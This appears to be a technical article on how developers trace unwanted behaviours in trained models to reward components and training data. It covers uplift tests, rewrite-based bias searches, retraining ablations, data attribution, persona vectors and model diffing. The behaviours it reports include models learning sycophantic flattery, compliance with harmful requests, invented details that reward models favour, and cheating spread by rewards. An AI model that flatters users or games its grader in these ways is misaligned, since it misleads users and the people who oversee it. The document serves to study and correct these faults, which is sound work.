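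OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward component and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, OpenAI relied on a written instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the model must not bring up creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

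The audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward was involved. But OpenAI reports how often the uplift was positive, not how large it was, and doesn't give the component's effective weight, so the net incentive remains unknown. OpenAI also doesn't describe retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown how many of the goblins that reward caused. The investigation started from words that people had already noticed, and the November check might have missed them if the researcher had not asked for them.

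### Features that occur together

Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, but the outputs still differ in many ways. A response that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had built the Nerdy reward to encourage playfulness, so the word itself may not have raised the score. Removing the component was reasonable whether or not it did. But the difference would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had wanted to keep the Nerdy style and only penalize creature words, because a reward for playfulness in general could have produced another tic in their place.

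Length and quality cause the same difficulty. In the proof example, the response that praises the proof also hides the error. Its high user-feedback score could reflect the praise or users' dislike of hearing about their mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to edit a response so that only the feature changes, then score both versions. Language models make such edits easy, but they also make unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how badly these extra changes can distort the result. They took movie reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and measured how much the initial vowel affected scores from a reward model called FsfairX. The true effect of the vowel should be about zero.

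One of these reviews began with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words, and scored −7.6. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite it to begin with a consonant, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect on this review's score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by two points.

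RATE always makes this second comparison. For a response *y* that has the feature, it computes

$$\delta = R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\text{Re}(y, 0)\bigr)$$

where R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that removes the feature and Re(·, 1) is a rewrite that puts it back. For a response that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then takes it out. The average of δ is the estimated effect. As Reber and colleagues put typos into more of the words, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both drifted further from zero, while the double rewrite stayed close to it.

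The researchers prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and the total reward must be the sum of the reward for the feature and the reward for those side effects. A rewriter that adds bullet points whenever it makes an answer more helpful, but leaves the layout alone when it makes an answer less helpful, would break the first condition. No objective test can tell whether a rewrite is good enough, so someone has to read a sample. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

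The choice of starting responses can also matter. Removing praise from responses that have it may have a different effect from adding praise to responses that lack it, and Reber and colleagues found that the difference between removing and adding can be large. Removals are probably better for explaining an existing habit, because they start from responses in which the model showed it.

On several leading reward models of the time, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons. They also looked at a model that NCSOFT built to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimate, it improved on length less than the plain comparison suggested.

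However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The two studies tested different models, and neither result can replace a measurement on the developer's own grader.

To use RATE on a blended reward, the developer scores every pair of rewrites with every component. This also checks the rewriter. Removing the praise from a response without changing its verdict on the proof should not change the correctness score. If it does, either the rewriter changed the mathematics or the correctness grader is sensitive to tone.

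### A feature can gain without earning anything

Rewriting isolates what the grader responds to, but training can also reinforce features that merely occur alongside it. Suppose the model uses goblin metaphors mostly in its clearest explanations, and a grader rewards clarity. Editing the goblins out would leave the scores unchanged, so the rewrite test would show zero uplift. Training would still tend to make goblins more common, because rollouts that contain them have higher advantages. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) makes the same point about human preference data, where a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

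It is therefore worth running both the plain comparison and the rewrite test. Higher advantage for rollouts with the feature than for those without it indicates that training is currently reinforcing the feature. The rewrite test indicates whether changing the grader would stop that. If the plain uplift is large and the rewritten one is near zero, the developer should look for what occurs alongside the feature, or get the model to produce rollouts that contain one without the other.

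### Searching for features that nobody has named

All of this assumes that the developer already suspects a behavior. The simplest way to search without a specific behavior in mind is to compute the uplift of every word in the saved rollouts and look at the largest values. But if the developer tested 50,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here makes it one in a million.

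A search of this kind needs more data than a test of one word. Suppose a word appears in one rollout out of a group of 16 and has a standardized uplift of 0.1. A developer who picked the word in advance would need roughly 840 such groups for an 80% chance of detecting the uplift, and one who tested all 50,000 words would need about 3,500. A word that occurs in one rollout in a thousand would appear about 5,300 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's. A developer could therefore find a fairly rare tic in the full log of a long run, but a sample of a few hundred responses would probably not contain it.

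Word counts are little use for detecting flattery, because it has no fixed vocabulary. Movva and colleagues instead look for differences in meaning. They analyze preference data, which developers use to train many reward models and which consists of pairs of responses with a human's choice between them. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe each difference using about four entries from a list of 32. A language model then reads five pairs with high values on an entry and writes a short description of what distinguishes the responses, such as emoji use.

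The descriptions may be wrong, so another language model applies each one to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any description that doesn't match the entry's values. A regression then estimates how each remaining feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

On seven public datasets, these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC measures accuracy, and guessing scores 0.5. A reward model trained to predict these choices reached 0.766, so a few readable features accounted for about two thirds of its improvement over guessing.

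On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the response that beat the refusal was often unsafe. Preferences also differed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped on LMArena and Reddit but hurt on HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward component may already contain conflicting preferences before they combine it with others.

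Movva and colleagues tested the refusal finding by reversing the human choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a reward model trained on the original choices (chance is 25%). Accuracy on the other subjects stayed within the margin of error. This is stronger evidence than the regression because it shows that these labels had shaped the reward model.

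Another of their findings shows why someone still has to read the examples. In a dataset called Community Alignment, responses fared 34 points worse when they emphasized sustainability. In the examples, sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because the annotators were mostly center or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

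The method is poor at detecting whether correct answers are favored, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right and the researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers. But the procedure doesn't require human choices. A developer could use a component's own scores to pick the winner in each pair of responses, and get a list of features associated with high scores.

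### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a reward model more directly in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They train a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A second language model uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses, and the first model is rewarded when those judgments agree with the reward model's. After many rounds, the best rubrics approximate the reward model's preferences in plain language.

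Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models for chat. One reflected the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric valued concrete output highly, even with minor inaccuracies, and favored accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone. They call this tendency mild sycophancy and compare the risk to the GPT-4o episode. The other model reflected the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its rubric penalized invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

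A rubric for the thumbs-up signal would have helped before that launch, but it would not have been enough. On new pairs, the judge using the ordinary-user rubric agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody edited responses to test whether each criterion mattered on its own. The two groups also judged different prompts and responses, so the differences between their rubrics don't reflect taste alone. Each criterion in a rubric is best treated as a hypothesis to check with an uplift test.

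### Searches that test their own guesses

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses rewriting as part of its search for biases. A language model takes sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. For each feature, a rewriter produces two minimally different versions of a response, one with the feature and one without. Because both versions are rewrites, some of the rewriter's side effects should cancel, much as they do in RATE.

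The feature counts as a bias if the reward model on average scores the version that has it higher, while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the one that lacks it. The judge is needed because reward models have many preferences that nobody would want to remove. The program keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process.

The researchers ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, with prompts on 20 topics. Seven of the topics yielded 17 candidates in total. Ten of these held up for both the reward model and the judge on fresh prompts, with three rewriters from different companies.

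The strangest preference, which a developer probably wouldn't think to test for, was for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search reached it by accident, after one of the sampled responses had a typo. Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but the next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

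Another candidate bias appeared on questions about invented events, where the reward model seemed to give higher scores to responses with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested false details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. The description a search produces may therefore cover only one instance of a wider bias, which is worth testing by hand.

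The same reward model also gave higher scores to responses with bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but it gave higher scores to lists only on requests for how-to guides. A developer who tested lists only on the broad mix would have missed this effect.

To find out what the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, such as a preference for answers that begin with "Sure". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise overwhelmed the bias. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature. Later rounds of variation can reach features missing from the sample, as they did with the triple spaces, but a rare word like "goblin" is still hard for this kind of search to find.

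Wang and colleagues studied only one family of reward models. *BiasScope* describes an automatic search for unknown biases in language models that act as judges, which many blends include. A high benchmark rank offers little reassurance. *UNMASK* (2026) applied its own search to RewardBench 2 and found that surface features such as length, headings and, in mathematics, a teacherly opening helped separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so a reward model could earn part of its score by relying on them.

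### How often a plausible explanation is wrong

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of why a reward model scored two responses differently. A language model proposes a feature that may account for the difference. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on explanations that had passed and failed had pass rates of 38% to 48%.

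So even the trained explainers were wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of them would pass both halves of the test. A single explanation from a language model is therefore weak evidence about a reward, even if it sounds sensible.

The explanations can still be useful when taken together. From 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six candidate biases, including padding, needlessly formal wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They then trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones that had these features. Its score on a benchmark of such biases rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement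 came from having more data.

Wang and colleagues caution that a model may never learn some of the biases they found, because text with those features may be too far from what the model normally writes. A developer who finds such a bias can search the saved rollouts for the feature. Even if the feature is absent, a later checkpoint or a different starting model could produce it, and training would then reinforce it.

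## Tracing a behavior to its cause by retraining and data attribution

An uplift test can show that a component rewards flattery, but the model might have become just as flattering without that component. To find out, the developer retrains the model without the component, keeps everything else the same, and compares how often the two models flatter. This is the strongest causal evidence available because the developer changes only the component.

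"Everything else" includes the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the other graders and the number of steps. The effective weights are harder to keep fixed. In the earlier example, where the weighted standard deviations were 0.1 for correctness and 0.3 for user feedback, removing feedback raises the effective weight of correctness from 0.32 to 1. If the new model flatters less, the cause could be the missing feedback score or the tripled influence of correctness. To separate the two, the developer can do an extra run that keeps the feedback component but shuffles its scores among the rollouts in each group. Shuffling preserves the spread of the scores but removes their connection to the responses.

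Runs with identical settings also differ by chance, so the developer has to repeat each one with several random seeds. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to about half of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In three runs that differed only in the seed, the trained model gave this answer on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. A developer who compared only one run that included a reward component with one that left it out could easily mistake a gap of that size for the component's effect.

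In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without the rollouts that had received the bonus. The behavior fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference on any seed, so the drop did not come from having less data. On one seed, the retrained model still gave the planted answer on about 65% of prompts, because the behavior came from the supervised training and the bonus had only strengthened it.

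Smaller effects take more seeds to detect. If the flattery rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, detecting a 1-point effect with 80% probability takes about 17 runs with the component and 17 without, while three of each are enough for a 5-point effect. The developer also needs about 8,200 responses from each model to tell a rate of 5% from one of 6%, but sampling responses takes little compute compared with training.

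*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an idea of the training cost. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and reversed one design choice at a time. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Three repeats of the full recipe gave a margin of error of ±0.02 for the pass rate at which training would level off.

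### Branching from a late checkpoint

A developer can save compute by starting from a checkpoint. If the checkpoint comes from 80% of the way through the run, the developer trains two copies to the end, one with the component and one without, and each uses a fifth of the compute of a full run.

But both copies inherit whatever the model has already learned from the component. In Nautiyal's main experiment, the bonus applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. Two branches from step 800, one with the bonus rule and one without, would have trained on the same rewards, so comparing them would have wrongly ruled out the bonus as the cause. A habit can also persist after its reward is removed if nothing penalizes it. If removing a component late makes no difference, that shows only that the model didn't need it to keep the habit for the rest of the run. A drop in the behavior is more informative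 because it shows that the component was still sustaining it.

A shortened run can also miss instability that appears later in training. In *The Art of Scaling*, some design choices became unstable only after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

### When components interact

Testing components one at a time can mislead even with unlimited seeds. In this invented example, a developer makes two changes to the reward and measures flattery after each possible run.

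| Changes in the run | Responses with flattery |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 6% |
| B only | 6% |
| A and B | 20% |

Each change adds 1 point when tested alone, so a developer might expect 7% flattery from both together. Removing either change from the full run lowers flattery by 14 points. The two removals add up to 28 points, although flattery rose by only 15. All of these measurements are correct, because the effect of each change depends on whether the other is present. A adds 1 point without B and 14 points with it. The 13-point difference is the *interaction*. OpenAI suspects that its GPT-4o changes combined in a similar way.

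The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total by averaging each change's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the changes. A contributes 1 point if added first and 14 if added second, for an average of 7.5. B also gets 7.5, and the two shares add up to 15. This divides responsibility fairly but is a poor guide to repairs, because removing either change alone lowers flattery by 14 points, and then removing the other lowers it by only 1 more.

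Components can also be redundant, like the two graders with identical scores in the section on logging. A leave-one-out test would wrongly rule out both as causes. *The Art of Scaling* reports a similar pattern for a numerical setting. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated limit on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 in a basic recipe, but removing that setting from the finished recipe made little difference to the same model.

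A factorial experiment trains a model on every combination of reward terms, so it can measure interactions directly. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports a small one, in which models learned to gain higher access rights on Linux test machines. One model was trained with only the basic reward for success, and the others with an added round bonus, cost term or both. The round bonus lowered success at the end of training from 83% to 75% without the cost term, and from 87% to 79% with it. The effect was 8 points both times, so the estimated interaction is zero. However, each figure comes from 100 test runs, and the estimate combines the noise of all four, so its margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. The harm from the round bonus was also nearly hidden at the models' best checkpoints, where all four scored between 87% and 90%.

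### How many runs a developer needs

With K reward components, removing each one in turn takes K + 1 training runs, including the run with all components. Removing every pair as well takes 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 runs, and training on every combination takes 2^K.

| Components | Remove one at a time | Also remove every pair | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |

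Each configuration has to be trained once per seed. OpenAI listed five kinds of reward signal in its account of GPT-4o. Training every combination of five components with three seeds would take 96 runs, or about 1.5 million GPU-hours at 16,000 per run. An exact Shapley split also needs all of those combinations. A more realistic approach is to use the reward logs and uplift tests to pick the two or three most likely components, then train every combination of those.

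Even modest retraining plans can fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an attempt to remove the signals in a reward one by one. The run without the grounding signal ran out of memory at about step 618, and the run without the redundancy signal was still queued. When the researchers removed all the auxiliary signals together, the model began making tool calls indiscriminately, and they stopped the run around step 600. A developer can learn from a collapsed run like that that the removed signals kept training stable, but not whether they encouraged some subtler behavior.

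### From components to training examples

Retraining can also identify which examples caused a behavior, but only in large groups. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) says that removing examples one by one, or computing their Shapley values, takes a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models. *Data attribution* methods instead estimate how much each example contributed and rank the examples. The researcher then changes the highest-ranked ones and retrains to check the estimate.

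Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied this to OLMo 2 7B, an open model from AllenAI, which also released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. They studied its direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, whose data contained 378,341 pairs of responses. DPO trains a model to make the accepted response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

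After this stage, the model refused harmful requests, but if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, it complied about 7.6% of the time. The checkpoint from before DPO almost never complied with such requests. Xiao and Aranguri traced the change in four steps.

1. They collected 150 prompts on which only the new model complied, and only with the formatting instruction present. For each prompt they fed the new, harmful response and an old, harmless one through the *old* model, averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each response, and subtracted:

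$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{new}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{old}})$$

Here *p* is the prompt and $\bar a$ is the average activation, a long list of numbers describing the model's internal activity. The average of the 150 differences gives one direction for the behavior.

2. They did the same for every training pair *d*, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

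3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $v_d$ and $v_{\text{behavior}}$, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Training on a high-ranking pair should push the model toward the behavior.

4. They removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained from the old checkpoint and measured compliance again.

Before ranking anything, it is worth checking that the direction represents the behavior. When Xiao and Aranguri added it to the old model's activations, compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, while compliance with those that didn't hardly changed.

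They compared their ranking with two others. One, from a gradient method adapted from LESS, is based on how a training step on each pair would change the model's parameters and whether that change would make the behavior more likely. For the other, a language model judged how toxic the responses in each pair were. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance after retraining without the top-ranked pairs, compared with 7.6% when training on all the data.

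| Ranking | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language model as judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random | none | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

The activation method gave the largest reduction, 63%, but only with 30,000 pairs removed. With 3,000 removed, both of the more compute-intensive rankings did better. The random removals range from 6.7% to 8.2%, so gaps of about a point between methods may be noise from retraining.

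The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri therefore swapped the labels of the top 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them, which reduced harmful compliance by 78%, to 1.7%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs reduced it by 35%, so some of the benefit did not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas deletion did no measurable harm.

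Twenty language models had written the responses, and a few were overrepresented among the accepted responses in the top-ranked pairs. Removing all the data from four of those models cut harmful compliance by 85%, more than removing individual pairs ever did. That result used a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences separately.

The researchers had found the behavior using the same vectors. They computed the similarities between a random sample of user prompts and a random sample of training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group showed the model learning to put titles in bold, another showed longer replies to greetings, and a third showed compliance with harmful requests. A person had to read the examples and decide which groups mattered, but nobody had to name the behavior in advance, whereas OpenAI's researchers had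 to do so with goblins.

### When no small set of examples is responsible

This kind of attribution works if a limited number of examples causes the behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried it on a habit that turned out to have no such source. They asked OLMo 3 7B, a successor to OLMo 2, factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs barely changed this. (Their calculation took the new response's activations from the new model, a version that Xiao and Aranguri had found less effective, so it was not an exact replication.)

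Retraining traced the sycophancy to the nearly half of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the accepted response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected one. On the researchers' test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The text showed no obvious sycophancy. Only 11 pairs in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in.

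The signal was spread thinly over many pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so someone could delete most of the data and see no improvement. A dataset may therefore still be the cause of a behavior when attribution fails. The Qwen pairs alone produced a larger effect than the full dataset, while the other large group, which GPT-4.1 had selected from the outputs of many models, produced less than half of the full effect on its own. The groups' contributions don't simply add up here either.

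Different tests can give different answers about which training stage caused sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On one benchmark, which also measures how often a model abandons a correct answer, OLMo 3 7B's rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training, while Blank and colleagues saw the rate more than double at that stage.

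Both results can be true because the tests differ greatly. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already abandoned most of its correct answers before preference training. Blank and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions and averaged over 11 objections, some as mild as "Are you sure?". A developer should therefore decide how to measure the behavior before looking for its cause. If much of the behavior was present before reinforcement learning, repeating that stage without one reward component can explain only what the stage added.

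### When the model writes its own training data

DPO trains on a fixed list of pairs, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps producing new rollouts. Xiao and Aranguri note that nobody has tested whether their method extends to reinforcement learning.

The algebra at least carries over. For a group of rollouts $y_i$ to the same prompt, the counterpart of "accepted minus rejected" is a sum weighted by advantage:

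$$v_{\text{group}} = \sum_i A_i \, \bar a(p, y_i)$$

With two rollouts whose advantages are +1 and −1, this is the DPO formula. Under GRPO, each advantage is a sum of contributions from the components, so the vector splits in the same way:

$$v_{\text{group}} = \sum_k e_k \sum_i z_{ik} \, \bar a(p, y_i)$$

Here $e_k$ is the effective weight of component *k* and $z_{ik}$ is its standardized score for rollout *i*. Comparing each component's part with the direction for flattery would suggest which component was pushing the model toward flattery, and on which prompts. This is a proposal until someone checks it by retraining. It also requires the text of the rollouts. Nautiyal's logs kept only hashes, short codes from which the text can't be recovered, so he had to generate fresh responses for part of his analysis.

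Rollouts also affect later rollouts. If training on one rollout makes goblins slightly more likely, more goblins appear in later rollouts, and the reward can then reinforce them. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing attribution methods ignore this effect, and that the resulting errors may compound from round to round. Its method therefore covers one round of training at a time, during which the data are fixed, and uses gradients to estimate how much each record contributed to that round's update. This can identify records that encouraged a behavior in that round, but it can't show what the final model would have been like without them.

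Nautiyal's planted word provides a rare test of attribution in this setting, since he knew which rollouts had received the bonus. About 40% of the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest had received it, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behavior, did about as well. The bonus created the differences in score that GRPO needs for an update, so steps with large gradients tended to be steps with a bonus. Within the early steps, where the bonus applied, every method did no better than chance.

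Ranking individual rollouts was no more reliable. By the checkpoint he analyzed, most responses to the test word already contained the planted answer, so how typical a response was for the model predicted whether it had the behavior. After he corrected for this, the gradient method's AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. Sampling new responses from the second model lowered its AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. The only measurement that gave a consistent result on all three seeds was the gradient of the planted word's own tokens, which aligned with a target built from real responses but not with one that put the word at the start of a reply. That may help with verbal tics, but flattery has no single word to measure. The experiment used one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

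Most other work on attribution in this kind of training has had different aims. *SimHack* (2026) models how rewarding a cheat on one training prompt changes the chance of cheating on others, to find the prompts from which cheating could spread. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses gradients to select useful training prompts. There is no well-tested way to trace an unexpected behavior back through a long run to the rollouts that caused it.

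Tracing preferences is easier when the suspected cause is a learned grader, because the grader's training data are fixed. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports an experiment that reversed some of the human choices used to train a reward model, either 6.56% of them to favor long answers or 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. Gradient-based scores identified the reversed choices better than any of the simpler methods tested. A developer could use these scores on a user-feedback model after an uplift test has shown that the model rewards flattery.

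### Flagging data in advance with persona vectors

Attribution normally starts from a behavior the model has already learned, but Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 partly to find risky data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers find it by contrasting text that shows the trait with text that doesn't.

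Kowal and colleagues explain and test the resulting score, called the projection difference. For a training prompt *x* with a sample answer *y*, it is

$$v^{\top}\bigl[\bar a(x, y) - \bar a(x, y')\bigr]$$

where *v* is the persona vector and *y′* is the answer that the current model would give. A high score means that the sample answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so imitating it should strengthen the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard gradient method. Leaving out the model's own answer reduced the time to 57 seconds.

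The faster version worked well on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset. Training on all the English data raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on the 5% ranked safest raised it to only 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The scores used to rank the data were less reliable when the data looked unlike the trait. Training on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes can also make a model more malicious in general, but the faster version sometimes failed completely to find these harmful examples. Yang and colleagues used similar projections to compare datasets for sycophancy and describe the results as suggestive rather than causal.

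The projection difference has to be adapted for reinforcement learning because the model's own answers are the training data, so *y* and *y′* come from the same source and their average difference is zero. A developer can instead check whether rollouts with more of the trait get higher advantages. Before training, they sample rollouts from the starting model, score them with the blended reward and measure the correlation between trait and advantage within each group. This is the uplift test from the previous section with a persona vector in place of a word search, and it has the same weakness with features that merely occur together.

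The directions seem stable enough to use throughout a run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that three concept directions barely changed during reinforcement learning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between the before and after versions, whether or not the model had been able to cheat. The researchers used the direction for taking shortcuts to score rollouts during training on programming problems. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished OLMo 3 model. A developer could therefore extract a vector for flattery once before the run and log each rollout's score on it alongside the reward components.

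## Comparing what checkpoints say and do

Retraining and data attribution can explain a change in behavior once someone has noticed it. To find such changes, a developer can give two checkpoints the same prompts and look for systematic differences in their responses. This is the simplest form of *model diffing*. It doesn't require reward logs or weights, so an outsider can also use it on two released models.

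The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix a set of prompts and the sampling settings (system prompt, temperature, tools, length limit), and collect a response to every prompt from each checkpoint.
2. Show a language model each prompt with its two responses, and have it list the differences.
3. Cluster the listed differences by meaning, and have a language model summarize each cluster as a testable hypothesis, such as "the later checkpoint gives shorter answers".
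4. Test each hypothesis on prompts that played no part in producing it.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) add some useful safeguards in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Before clustering, they replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. They then count how often each model had the property, and drop the cluster if neither model accounts for at least 65% of the cases. Finally, a judge sees the two responses in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis refers to, and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither.

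If the judge picks the predicted model on $n_+$ of *n* prompts and the other model on $n_-$, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

These two numbers are worth keeping separate. A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, has the same net score ($n_+ - n_-$, divided by *n*) as one that the judge finds on every prompt but attributes correctly only 55% of the time. The rare behavior may be a serious change, but the common one may not be real, because about one false hypothesis in 70 would reach 55% by luck on 500 prompts.

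### What the procedure found in three pairs of models

Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on another 500. They compared the language-model pipeline with one based on a sparse autoencoder. In the autoencoder pipeline, a separate model reads all the responses, the autoencoder converts that model's internal activity into a list of features, and the program looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's. The two pipelines scored about the same on accuracy and frequency, but the language model's descriptions were usually more general.

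One pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language-model pipeline reported that the newer version used tables, while the autoencoder pipeline reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which models use to type tables. A text search confirmed that the share of responses with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Average accuracy on this pair was 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder pipeline, compared with more than 87% for both on the other two pairs, which had planted behaviors. Two checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run are probably more like the Gemini pair, so a developer can expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

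The researchers next compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100%, meaning the judge picked the predicted model every time. Luck can't explain this, although with only 17 cases the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. A developer who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would have found this one far below the observation that answers had become shorter (from 496 tokens to 68 on average).

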